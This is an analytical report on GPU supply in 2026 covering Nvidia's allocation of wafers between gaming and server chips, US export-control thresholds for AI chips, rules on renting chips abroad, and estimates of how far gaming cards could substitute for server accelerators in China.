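*Micron reportedly ends production of 2GB GDDR7* (Murtaza, 2026) said in September that Micron had quietly stopped making both versions of its 2 GB GDDR7 chip, only months after increasing production. If this unconfirmed report is correct, Samsung and SK hynix are the only companies still making chips of the size that the RTX 5090 uses.

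### Competition for wafers

Nvidia earns much more from a wafer of server chips than from a wafer of gaming chips. A wafer yields about 30 Blackwells, which would sell for around $2.1 million at $70,000 each. Another wafer yields 70 GB202 dies, enough for RTX 5090s worth $140,000 in total at the launch price. Both totals ignore defective dies, and the server figure includes the cost of HBM, CoWoS and other parts. Even so, the gap is wide enough to give Nvidia a strong reason to serve its data center customers first.

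Nvidia can't turn every gaming wafer into server accelerators, though, because the accelerators also need HBM. Without more HBM, the extra processor dies would sit in storage, so Nvidia would lose little by using those wafers for gaming cards.

The RTX PRO 6000 workstation card is a more direct competitor, because it uses the same die as the RTX 5090 and three times as much GDDR7. Nvidia can sell it to AI customers without using HBM or CoWoS. Demand for such cards appears strong. Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、8〜10月期は売上高倍増 フアン氏辞任後の初決算* (2026) attributes the latest 42 percent annual growth in Edge Computing to Blackwell workstations and to computing for physical AI, such as robots.

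TSMC's move to newer processes also limits the supply of chips for gaming cards. Rubin's switch to 3-nanometer wafers may not have left more 4-nanometer wafers for these cards, for two reasons. TSMC is converting equipment used for its 5-nanometer family, which includes the 4-nanometer process, and Nvidia was still selling large numbers of Blackwell server chips, which also use 4-nanometer wafers, in late 2026.

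Gaming also appears to have a lower profit margin than Nvidia as a whole. S&P Global (2026) gives a gross margin of 58 percent for gaming in the quarter that ended in July, while Nvidia reported 75 percent for the whole company. The gaming figure is probably an estimate, since Nvidia no longer publishes gaming results.

### Reported production cuts

The first reports of large cuts came in late 2025. *Nvidia could slash GeForce RTX 50 production by up to 40%* (Sims, 2025) relayed a claim from Board Channels, a Chinese forum for the hardware trade, that Nvidia was considering making 30 to 40 percent fewer RTX 50 cards in the first half of 2026. Benchlife heard that Nvidia would cut production of two models with 16 GB of memory but gave no percentage.

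In early 2026, Kundu's *Nvidia is reportedly cutting RTX 50-series production to focus on AI demand* described smaller cuts of 15 to 20 percent, lasting until at least the third quarter. The claim came from the YouTube channel Moore's Law Is Dead, which cited an unnamed distributor and an unnamed retailer. The distributor said Nvidia had sold far more AI products than it could easily supply.

The unnamed board maker quoted by TweakTown gave a plausible account of how Nvidia chose which models to cut. Nvidia was supposedly pausing the RTX 5060 but still supplying the RTX 5050 and the 8 GB RTX 5060 Ti. The 5050 uses older GDDR6 memory, while the 5060 Ti is faster than the 5060 and uses the same amount of GDDR7. A company short of memory would make this choice because it earns more per gigabyte from the 5060 Ti than from the 5060. The board maker also expected kit prices to rise soon and base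 card prices to rise by about 30 percent.

According to Kundu, Asus announced that it was discontinuing the RTX 5070 Ti, then withdrew the statement after Nvidia said publicly that it would continue shipping every RTX 50 model. That doesn't rule out a cut in supply, since Nvidia could ship only a small number of each.

Shipment data don't support the larger claims. Peddie's growth rates imply that about 11.4 million boards shipped in the first quarter of 2026. Adding the second quarter's 12.5 million gives about 23.9 million for the first half, compared with about 23.7 million for the second and third quarters of 2025. Nvidia's share is above 90 percent, so a 30 percent cut in its shipments from the 2025 level would have removed about 6.5 million boards, enough to show clearly in the totals.

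Smaller cuts may have happened. Board makers could have covered part of a shortfall from stock, and the reported percentages may have been cuts from Nvidia's production plans rather than from its earlier output. The totals also don't show whether buyers got the models they wanted, because a year with more RTX 5050s and fewer RTX 5090s could have the same total.

Weak demand is another possible reason for a cut. HotHardware's *NVIDIA May Slash GeForce RTX 50 GPU Production* suggested in late 2025 that expensive memory would discourage people from building PCs, so Nvidia would want to avoid unsold cards. Demand did weaken. Desktop processor shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 33 percent lower than a year earlier, and Nvidia said that high memory and system prices had slowed its consumer PC sales.

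Graphics board shipments rose 6.6 percent over the same year, while the rest of the PC market fell. The head of Jon Peddie Research had expected the PC and graphics board market to shrink by almost 10 percent in 2026, as I-Connect007 reported. Peddie found that sales of expensive boards jumped as prices went up, and suggested that people were buying before prices rose further. Purchases for AI work could have contributed too, but the published totals don't separate them.

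### The reported halt of the RTX 5090

The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* (October 10, 2026) described a leaked notice from an unidentified factory. According to the notice, Nvidia would stop making every version of the RTX 5090, including the "D" models for China. It would also stop making the 16 GB RTX 5080, and a new 24 GB version would become the top gaming card. A second leaker agreed and added that all GB202 dies would go into professional and data center cards.

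Nvidia had not announced any of this. Both leakers follow the graphics card trade closely, but the second may have been relying on the same notice, so their agreement isn't strong confirmation.

The plan would make commercial sense. AI companies that had been buying RTX 5090s to save money would have to buy Nvidia's professional cards instead, which VGC notes cost far more. VGC also notes that AMD has no gaming card to compete with the RTX 5090, so Nvidia could withdraw the card without losing its lead. This motive is a theory that Nvidia has not stated itself.

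The memory details also fit Micron's reported exit. The RTX 5090 and the 16 GB RTX 5080 both use 2 GB chips, while a 24 GB RTX 5080 would need eight 3 GB chips. A shortage of the smaller chips would give Nvidia another reason to drop those two cards, though both reports could be wrong.

The RTX PRO 6000 needs 188 of 192 blocks to work, while the RTX 5090 needs 170. If Nvidia stopped making the gaming card, it would need slower professional cards to use the dies with 170 to 187 working blocks. It could also sell a small number of RTX 5090s from time to time.

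The RTX 5090 was already scarce, and news of a production halt gives shops and resellers a reason to raise prices, so the high prices don't prove that production has stopped. Little of the markup reaches Nvidia unless it also charges board makers more for the kits it sells them.

### Whether gaming supply is less constrained

Gaming cards are easier to manufacture than server accelerators. Many companies can package and assemble them, and the industry already makes about 48 million graphics boards a year. If Nvidia and the memory makers assigned more wafers to gaming cards, production could rise without new CoWoS lines or HBM plants.

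Gaming cards can still be hard to buy because AI products get priority for the wafers. A few specialized steps limit the supply of server accelerators, while the supply of gaming cards depends largely on what is left after AI demand is met. Nvidia's statements and the high price of the RTX 5090 are stronger evidence of this than the rumored cuts. The effect is clearest for the RTX 5090, which AI buyers also want. Total shipments show that cheaper cards remained available in large numbers.

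Relieving a bottleneck in the server supply chain could therefore make gaming cards scarcer. If TSMC adds CoWoS capacity, Nvidia can package more accelerators and will need more processor dies and HBM for them. Making more HBM leaves less DRAM capacity for graphics memory. Better HBM yields could help gamers, because memory makers would need fewer wafers for the same number of stacks, unless AI customers bought the extra HBM.

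A fall in AI spending would free wafers and memory fairly quickly, but memory makers don't expect such a fall soon. According to HotHardware, SK hynix predicted in late 2025 that the memory shortage might ease in 2028. By October 2026 it expected the shortage to last through 2030.

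## What the export rules count and which chips they catch

Since October 2022, US rules have limited which AI chips companies may send to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, relies mostly on measurements of a chip to decide whether it needs a license. It has changed the measurements several times, and its choices show what regulators thought made a chip useful for training large models.

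Controlled AI chips are classified as 3A090, and computers that contain them as 4A090. A company generally needs a license to send either to China, and BIS's default is to refuse it.

### The link test of 2022

Under the first rule, a chip needed a license only if it met two conditions. Its arithmetic rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bits in each number, had to be at least 4,800, and its connections to chips other than memory had to carry at least 600 GB/s, counting both directions. Nvidia's A100 scores 4,992 for arithmetic and has exactly 600 GB/s of link bandwidth, so BIS probably set both limits with that chip in mind.

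The link condition excluded gaming cards from the controls without naming them. The RTX 4090, which went on sale the same month, scores 5,285 for arithmetic, slightly more than the A100, but its PCIe connection carries only 64 GB/s.

The same condition let Nvidia sell the H800 in China without a license just by slowing the chip's links to 400 GB/s. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced link speed with a measure called performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. BIS wanted to stop buyers from replacing one banned chip with several smaller ones. It also wanted simpler calculations, according to the rule that made the change, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023).

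### TPP and performance density

The 2023 rule measures arithmetic as total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second (in trillions) × bits per number

Chip makers already count a multiplication and an addition as two operations, so TPP is the advertised rate in TFLOPS times the number of bits in the number format. If a chip supports several formats, its TPP is the highest result. The H200 performs 1,979 TFLOPS in 8-bit FP8, which gives a TPP of 15,832, and its 16-bit rate gives the same result.

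The RTX 5090 has a TPP of 6,704, based on the 838 TFLOPS it reaches in FP8 when its tensor cores add up products in 16-bit precision. Nvidia limits the more accurate 32-bit addition to half speed, or 419 TFLOPS, which would give a TPP of 3,352. The higher figure counts because the rule uses the theoretical maximum. The card's TPP is therefore 42 percent of an H200's, although its arithmetic rate with 32-bit addition is only 21 percent of the H200's.

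Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor die in square millimeters. The thresholds appear in Mondaq's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related To Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. Class 3A090.a, the stricter one, covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Class 3A090.b covers less powerful chips:

- a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92
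- a TPP of at least 1,600, with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92

If a designer cut an H200 die into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but its density would still be about 19, so all four would need a license. To avoid both classes at that TPP, the designer would have to spread each quarter over nearly 2,500 square millimeters of silicon, three times the area of the whole H200 die. The designer could instead keep each chip below a TPP of 1,600, where density doesn't matter, but replacing one H200 would then take ten chips, all exchanging data with one another. The rule no longer includes link speed, but leaving such small chips unrestricted is reasonable only because combining them is slow and expensive.

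The table applies the tests of 2022 and 2023 to seven chips, including some that came out after the test in question.

| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Link bandwidth, both directions | In the controlled class under the 2022 test? | Under the 2023 test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
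| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | No | No |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | 64 GB/s | No | Yes, but an exception is available |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 8.9 | 128 GB/s | No | Yes, but an exception is available |
| RTX 5090 D | 4,750 | 6.3 | 128 GB/s | No | No |

Nvidia clearly designed the H20 around these numbers. Its TPP is 32 points below one threshold, and its density is just below another.

### The data center test

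Without the link condition, BIS needed another way to separate gaming cards from server accelerators. It chose to look at whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. A chip that was neither designed nor marketed for data centers and has a TPP below 4,800 is outside class 3A090, whatever its density. The RTX 5090 D, a version of the RTX 5090 for China, qualifies for this exemption. If Nvidia marketed an identical card for data centers, its density of 6.3 would put it in the stricter class.

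The strongest gaming cards exceed 4,800, so they are in the class, but a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) can cover them. The exporter notifies BIS at least 25 days before shipping to China and may ship without a license if BIS doesn't object. The exception also covers data center chips in 3A090.b but not those in 3A090.a, such as the H200.

The test depends partly on how Nvidia describes its products, so it is easier to manipulate than a measurement. The RTX 5090 and the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 contain the same die, yet only the gaming card is eligible for the exception. Nvidia's driver license forbids data center use of gaming cards, which also helps the company argue that it doesn't market them for that purpose.

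Nvidia hasn't relied on the exception for its best cards. After the 2023 rule, it withdrew the RTX 4090 from China and introduced the RTX 4090 D, which has fewer active processing blocks and a TPP of about 4,700. In the next generation, it sold the RTX 5090 D, which has as many active blocks as the RTX 5090 but a lower limit on its tensor cores. Nvidia advertises 2,375 trillion AI operations per second for the RTX 5090 D and 3,352 trillion for the RTX 5090. Those figures are for 4-bit numbers and include the shortcut for matrices that are half zeros. Halving them to remove the shortcut and multiplying by four for the bit length gives TPPs of 4,750 and 6,704.

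In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the RTX 5090 D with a version that has the same arithmetic rate but 24 GB of memory instead of 32 and a quarter less memory bandwidth. TPP and density don't explain those cuts, so Nvidia may have been responding to an unpublished BIS limit on memory bandwidth.

The NAC license exception still seems to exist, since it isn't among the exceptions that National Law Review (2026) lists as abolished by BIS in November 2026. In principle, then, an exporter could still notify BIS and ship ordinary RTX 5090s to China.

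A large cluster of gaming cards in China could still fall under a separate control on supercomputers. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (100,000 TFLOPS) of 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaflops of 32-bit arithmetic in a space of up to 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of three or four houses. About 1,900 RTX 5090s would reach the 32-bit limit. Suppliers who know that their goods will go into such a machine in China need a license even for many ordinary chips and computers. One company complained to BIS that this requirement could stop the shipment of a standard laptop.

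BIS explained in the 2023 rule that a supercomputer typically has thousands of cores in one place, joined by a fast network, and that computers connected over the internet across long distances don't count. A training run spread across distant machines, such as INTELLECT-1, would therefore fall outside the supercomputer control.

### Later tests of memory and links

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the export controls as class 3A090.c. The class covers memory with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimeter. An HBM4 stack delivers 2,000 GB/s, so it would have to cover 1,000 square millimeters, more than any processor die, to stay within the limit. Each GDDR7 chip on an RTX 5090 delivers about 112 GB/s and is large enough to stay well under the limit. The control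 therefore covers server memory but not graphics memory. It applies to HBM sold separately, which Huawei needs for its own accelerators. HBM inside a finished accelerator counts as part of that chip, so Nvidia could keep selling the H20 for a few more months.

The H20 has little computing power but fast memory and full-speed NVLink, so it runs trained models well. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia directly, without publishing a rule, that it needed a license to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link bandwidth or a combination of the two. Officials were thus using link speed again, eighteen months after BIS had dropped it from its published test. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use. Sales later resumed under licenses, after Jensen Huang,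 then Nvidia's chief executive, agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*.

In January 2026, under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS began to consider applications to export chips to China case by case if the chip had a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 is well within both limits, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, barely meets the first. The Blackwell Ultra exceeds both. Graphics memory and HBM both count toward the bandwidth total, so a designer would gain nothing by switching from one to the other. The policy sets no limit on link bandwidth, but the exporter has to report it and an independent laboratory in the United States has to check it.

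The exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- The total TPP of the chips it sends to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to US customers in the same model.
- The sales can't delay American orders or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users.
- The buyer has to screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely, and keep military users out.

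Read literally, the condition on factory capacity would have been hard for an exporter to meet during much of 2026, because the H200 and Blackwell use the same scarce parts.

The easier terms apply only to chips exported from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so the chips have to pass through the United States, where the independent laboratory tests them and the government collects a 25 percent tariff.

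### Nvidia stops shipping H200s

The United States approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but China's government restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). That is nearly 300 times the number of chips DeepSeek used to train V3. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

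On November 17, 2026, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason. According to the Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Huang, the main advocate of these sales, had left the previous week after reports of an affair with a woman under US government investigation for possibly helping Chinese intelligence and chip smugglers. Nvidia also created a board committee on national security and export controls.

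When Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to China, Washington still permitted licensed sales of the H20 and H200 and still barred Blackwell and Rubin, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. The halt therefore reflects Nvidia's political position, and perhaps Beijing's refusal to let the chips in, more than the H200's place in the rules.

### Renting chips abroad

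Chinese companies that couldn't buy Blackwells could still rent time on someone else's in Malaysia or Singapore. In 2023, BIS had begun requiring a license for chips sent anywhere in the world to a company headquartered in China, which restricted buying chips abroad but not renting them. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that the requirement still applied.

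Since November 19, 2026, a supplier has needed a license to send controlled chips to any foreign data center if it knows the data center gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The same applies to companies from Macau and from countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) converts the threshold into numbers of chips. The table adds figures for Rubin and the RTX 5090, calculated from their peak rates.

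| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 |

The cluster that trained DeepSeek-V3 had a TPP of about 32 million, so renting it would have needed a license. At the speed DeepSeek reached, 758 of the same chips would have taken nearly five months to train the model instead of 54 days. The limit therefore allows serious work but not a frontier training run. Because the limit is fixed in TPP, it allows fewer chips as each generation's TPP rises, and two Rubin racks already exceed it.

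BIS adds up the chips in "linked data centers", so splitting them among several sites doesn't avoid the limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes these as sites whose connections let them operate as a single pool. The connection can be digital as well as physical, so sites that train one model together with DiLoCo would probably count. The new rule fits the evidence from internet training better than BIS's 2023 position, which treated computers joined over the internet as different from a supercomputer.

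A company could still rent 700 H200s from each of several unrelated data centers, because the rule adds up capacity by data center rather than by customer. But BIS says a second test, in its 2023 control, already applied wherever a Chinese company was the exclusive or main remote user, with more than 50 percent of the data center's computing. Many lawyers had read that control more narrowly, and BIS now asks companies that broke it to report themselves. A Chinese company that rents a minority share in several large facilities might stay within both tests, provided it doesn't link the sites.

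Suppliers have to find out who a data center's customers are and who owns them. If the data center won't provide this information, BIS presumes the supplier knew about the forbidden use. The obligation also continues after delivery. A data center that later starts selling too much computing to Chinese companies needs its own authorization, and those already doing so have 90 days to get a license.

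The rule also requires licenses for controlled chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports on the chips and their users. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm with data centers in Malaysia, was one company under scrutiny. It bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China.

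The rule also covers chip factories. BIS presumes that certain advanced processors belong in the data center class, and it has now removed some of the ways a factory could show otherwise when the designer is Chinese. This should make it harder to repeat the case in which TSMC unknowingly made Ascend dies for Huawei.

The rule doesn't cover computing rented inside the United States, because nobody has exported the chips. It also exempts systems that only recommend products or posts, although Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this. BIS will decide license applications case by case, and Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS hasn't said what factors it will consider.

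### Whether gaming cards count

As written, the November rule covers the strongest gaming cards, because it applies to all of class 3A090 except HBM sold separately. The exemption for chips not meant for data centers ends at a TPP of 4,800, which the RTX 4090 and RTX 5090 exceed, so both are in the class. The NAC exception does not apply, because the new control allows no license exceptions. A supplier would need a license to knowingly send RTX 5090s to a Malaysian data center that rented 2,000 of them to a Chinese company.

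The class excludes weaker cards and the RTX 5090 D. The new control wouldn't apply to a shipment of these cards to a data center, even if the data center bought thousands and rented them all to Chinese customers. It is less clear whether the cards would count toward the 12 million if the data center also bought controlled chips. The law firms that have summarized the rule don't discuss gaming cards, probably because few of their clients build data centers from them.

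Using TPP also restricts gaming cards more than their usefulness for training justifies. The 1,790 RTX 5090s at the threshold have the same total TPP as 758 H200s but do 16-bit training arithmetic only half as fast, because TPP counts the gaming card's faster but less accurate mode. The slow links between the RTX 5090s would widen the gap further.

### Why the controls fall on server accelerators

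*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate AI through chips. Large clusters are easy to detect, governments can count chips and keep people from getting them, and only a few companies make them. Most of these reasons apply much better to server accelerators than to gaming cards.

Server accelerators and gaming GPUs differ least in who makes them. Nvidia designs both and TSMC makes the dies for both, so a government could control the supply of either through those companies. Server accelerators also need HBM and advanced packaging, which are further chokepoints that gaming cards don't have. The two differ more in who buys them, since server accelerators go mostly to a few large buyers and gaming cards go to millions of people. A supplier can screen a data center by asking for its customer list,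 but that check isn't useful for gamers.

The controls also affect ordinary people very little. Gamers buy tens of millions of cards a year, and only the few most expensive models have a TPP above 4,800. One RTX 5090 amounts to less than a thousandth of the November threshold. Sastry, Heim and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such rules, partly to protect privacy.

These practical advantages would matter little if gaming cards were good substitutes, because controlling only the chips that are easy to control would push developers toward gaming cards. Nobody has found a Chinese laboratory that responded to the controls by training a leading model on RTX 4090s, and traces in recent models suggest they were trained on Blackwells instead.

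### Objections to the controls

Critics have good evidence that fixed thresholds lead chipmakers to design chips that fall just below them, such as the H800, the H20, the RTX 4090 D and the RTX 5090 D. Each new measurement still left a way around the rule, because a chip has several kinds of performance and a designer can lower whichever one is measured. BIS has started to respond by measuring more of them at once. It also requires H200 exporters to explain any change in a chip's specifications since launch, which should expose models altered to fit the rule.

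Even with these workarounds, Chinese buyers need several times as many H20s as H100s for the same training run, so the case for improving the thresholds is stronger than the case for abandoning them.

Another objection is that the controls cost American companies sales and help their competitors. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress replied that the rule would not affect total revenue because demand for chips such as Vera Rubin far exceeded supply. Kress is probably right while the shortage lasts, because Nvidia can sell the same chips to other buyers. Jefferies' estimate will matter more if supply catches up with demand.

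Restricting sales could also lead foreign companies to replace American technology. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese companies worked harder on their own accelerators after the 2022 controls, and that US officials came to think H200 sales might slow this work. Companies told BIS in 2023 that foreign manufacturers would remove American parts from their products to avoid the rules. But when the US did allow H200 sales, China held most of the chips at the border. China's government apparently wants domestic chips whether or not American ones are available, which limits what looser US rules could achieve.

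Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China". He may have been lobbying, but the remark fits reports that Chinese AI companies had rushed to reserve foreign data center capacity ahead of the rule.

The rules are also hard to follow. A company told BIS in 2023 that small businesses might stop legitimate exports because they couldn't tell what was allowed. The November 2026 rule is 132 pages long. This burden falls on suppliers and data centers in allied countries as well as on those that serve Chinese customers.

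### Proposals to limit how chips connect

A government could let companies sell powerful chips but limit how many can work together, instead of banning the sales. BIS asked for such ideas in its 2023 rule. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales et al., RAND, 2024) describes one called "fixed set". The manufacturer would assign each chip to a small group. Chips in the same group could exchange data at full speed, but the hardware would limit traffic with any other chip to a low rate. A buyer could then run models on one group but couldn't efficiently join thousands of groups for a training run.

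The limit on outside traffic would have to be very low. INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B were trained on groups of eight chips connected over the internet, so fixed sets of eight chips with internet-speed connections would still allow training of models with up to 72 billion parameters.

Answering questions in text requires much less traffic than training. Eight GPUs producing 100,000 tokens per second, at about 4 bytes per token, would need only 3.2 megabits per second to send out the text. At that rate, one site in the Covenant-72B run would need more than 80 minutes to upload its 2 GB update after only 20 minutes of training, and about a day to download the other sites' updates. But if the same limit applied to incoming data, loading a new 70-billion-parameter model in BF16 would take four days, and generating images or video would need more bandwidth.

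The largest models also need more than eight GPUs to run, so the groups would have to grow with the models. A group the size of a 72-GPU rack could do far more training by itself. Manufacturers would need to build the limit into the chip securely enough that a buyer with physical access couldn't remove it. Nvidia tried to restrict transfers between gaming cards in software, but the Puro-2B team got around the restriction.

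## Estimates of how far gaming cards could replace server accelerators

Chinese buyers who can't get enough server accelerators could stockpile gaming cards instead. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, by Erich Grunewald of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), is the most detailed forecast of what this would achieve. It predates the release of the RTX 5090. It concludes that Chinese buyers could probably acquire millions of gaming cards this decade and do significant AI work with them, but could not keep up with the frontier.

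### Three scenarios to 2035

IAPS simulated a "stockpiler", meaning Chinese organizations that buy as many high-end gaming cards as they can. In the baseline scenario, the stockpiler imports cards legally and avoids provoking tighter controls. IAPS considers this scenario likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly succeed and policy on gaming cards stays about the same.

In the massive investment scenario, the stockpiler spends heavily and keeps broad access to the market. IAPS finds this implausible because BIS would probably respond to imports on that scale. It therefore treats the result as an upper bound. In the improved enforcement scenario, the stockpiler can legally import fewer cards and has to smuggle others.

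A well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of gaming cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement could cut that number by about two-thirds. The stockpile would have at most about a fifth of the computing power that IAPS expected from Chinese-made AI chips. IAPS still thought the cards could replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, train a model with as much computation as IAPS expected OpenAI to use for GPT-5.

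### From cards to training capacity

A stockpile's training capacity depends on the number of cards, their speed, and how much of that speed they lose when they work together on a large model. IAPS used published research and interviews with distributed computing experts to estimate this loss. It concluded that a server accelerator would train large models about three times as fast as a gaming card in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035.

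That ratio can be used to check the GPT-4 claim. If an H100 achieves 400 TFLOP/s, a gaming card would achieve 133. At that speed, 100,000 cards would perform 10²⁵ operations in about nine days and 10²⁶ in about three months. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, according to The Decoder.

However, a ratio of three is probably too favorable to gaming cards for a model of that size. A rate of 133 TFLOP/s is 64 percent of the RTX 5090's BF16 peak, and researchers have reached shares that high only with small models or a few cards. IAPS expected gaming cards to be slower mainly because of their lower arithmetic rate and memory bandwidth, and thought engineers could manage the other problems, such as drivers and card shape.

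The slow links between cards are harder to overcome. With a batch of 60 million tokens and groups of eight cards, only about 29,000 cards can work efficiently on one training run, even if the stockpiler owns more. At half their peak speed, 29,000 RTX 5090s would need 38 days for 10²⁵ operations and more than a year for 10²⁶. A larger batch or larger groups would let more cards take part, but less efficiently. The other cards could train separate models or run finished ones, so a stockpile's total computing power overstates the largest model it can train.

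Epoch AI also simulated GPT-4-scale training on the GTX 580, the 2012-era card used to train AlexNet, and found it possible but very expensive. A buyer willing to waste enough money could use almost any chip, so the practical question is how gaming cards compare in cost with the alternatives.

### The price advantage has mostly gone

IAPS wrote that a high-end gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a server accelerator and offered three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar. Those figures were still about right when the RTX 5090 launched at $1,999. By September 2026 the card cost at least $5,000 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*), and in October custom versions started at $8,500 (Tom's Hardware, *Leaked video exposes how industrial-scale Chinese factories are dismantling RTX 5090s*).

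In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for a total of $1.7 million. That suggests a price in China of about $30,000 per chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 33,000 H100s. The table shows how many H100s a buyer could match by spending the same money on RTX 5090s.

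| Price of an RTX 5090 | Cards for $1 billion | H100s matched, at IAPS's 3-to-1 ratio | H100s matched, by peak BF16 rate | H100s matched, allowing for slow links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,999 | 500,000 | 167,000 | 106,000 | 55,000 |
| $5,000 | 200,000 | 67,000 | 42,000 | 22,000 |
| $8,500 | 118,000 | 39,000 | 25,000 | 13,000 |

The last column assumes eight-way tensor parallelism with standard drivers, a setup in which gaming cards spend 43 percent of their time computing and server accelerators spend 83 percent.

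At the launch price, the gaming cards are the better purchase under every assumption. At $8,500, they are slightly better with IAPS's ratio but much worse if slow links are taken into account. The break-even card price is $10,000 with IAPS's ratio, about $6,400 based on peak rates, and about $3,300 with slow links taken into account.

These figures leave out servers, networking and electricity, which would mostly count against the gaming cards. An order for 100,000 cards would also drive up their price. On the other hand, a Chinese buyer might struggle to find 33,000 H100s for sale.

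### What Chinese developers can get instead

IAPS expected the decision to stockpile gaming cards to depend mostly on the quality and supply of Chinese AI chips, which it thought would be about as fast as high-end gaming cards. Huawei's Ascend 910C is faster, with about 3.5 times the RTX 5090's 16-bit arithmetic rate.

China will make about 3.5 million AI chips in 2026, double the 2025 number, while demand is well above 5 million, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia gaming and workstation GPUs*. The 3.5 million presumably include many chips weaker than the 910C. IAPS had predicted that if domestic production rose sharply, there would be little interest in gaming cards except in the short term, but demand has risen even more than production.

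Smuggling has brought far more computing power into China than gaming cards are likely to. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had sent China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total computing power. The 90 percent confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, but indictments and investigative reporting alone point to nearly 300,000. Matching the peak arithmetic speed of 660,000 H100s would take about 3.1 million RTX 5090s, within the range that IAPS thought a stockpiler might reach in ten years.

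Renting was even easier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) described remote access through cloud companies as one of the easiest ways for buyers to get around the controls. INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that develops AI for finance and health, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in Jakarta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Those chips have about as much peak arithmetic throughput as 25,000 RTX 5090s, and the startup didn't have to import, house or cool them.

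That cluster is also about seven times the size at which suppliers have needed a license since November 2026. If BIS enforces the new rule well, some companies that would have rented Blackwells may reconsider gaming cards.

Frontier training has since outgrown the stockpile that IAPS imagined. IAPS compared that stockpile with training runs on tens of thousands of server accelerators, and GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. IAPS's later brief, *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, estimates that a Chinese laboratory would need 280,000 H200s to match xAI's Colossus 2 data center as it stood in March 2026. In peak arithmetic throughput, that equals 1.3 million RTX 5090s. A stockpile that took most of a decade to build would therefore roughly match one American data center of early 2026, before counting any loss from slow links.

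### A million cards in a year

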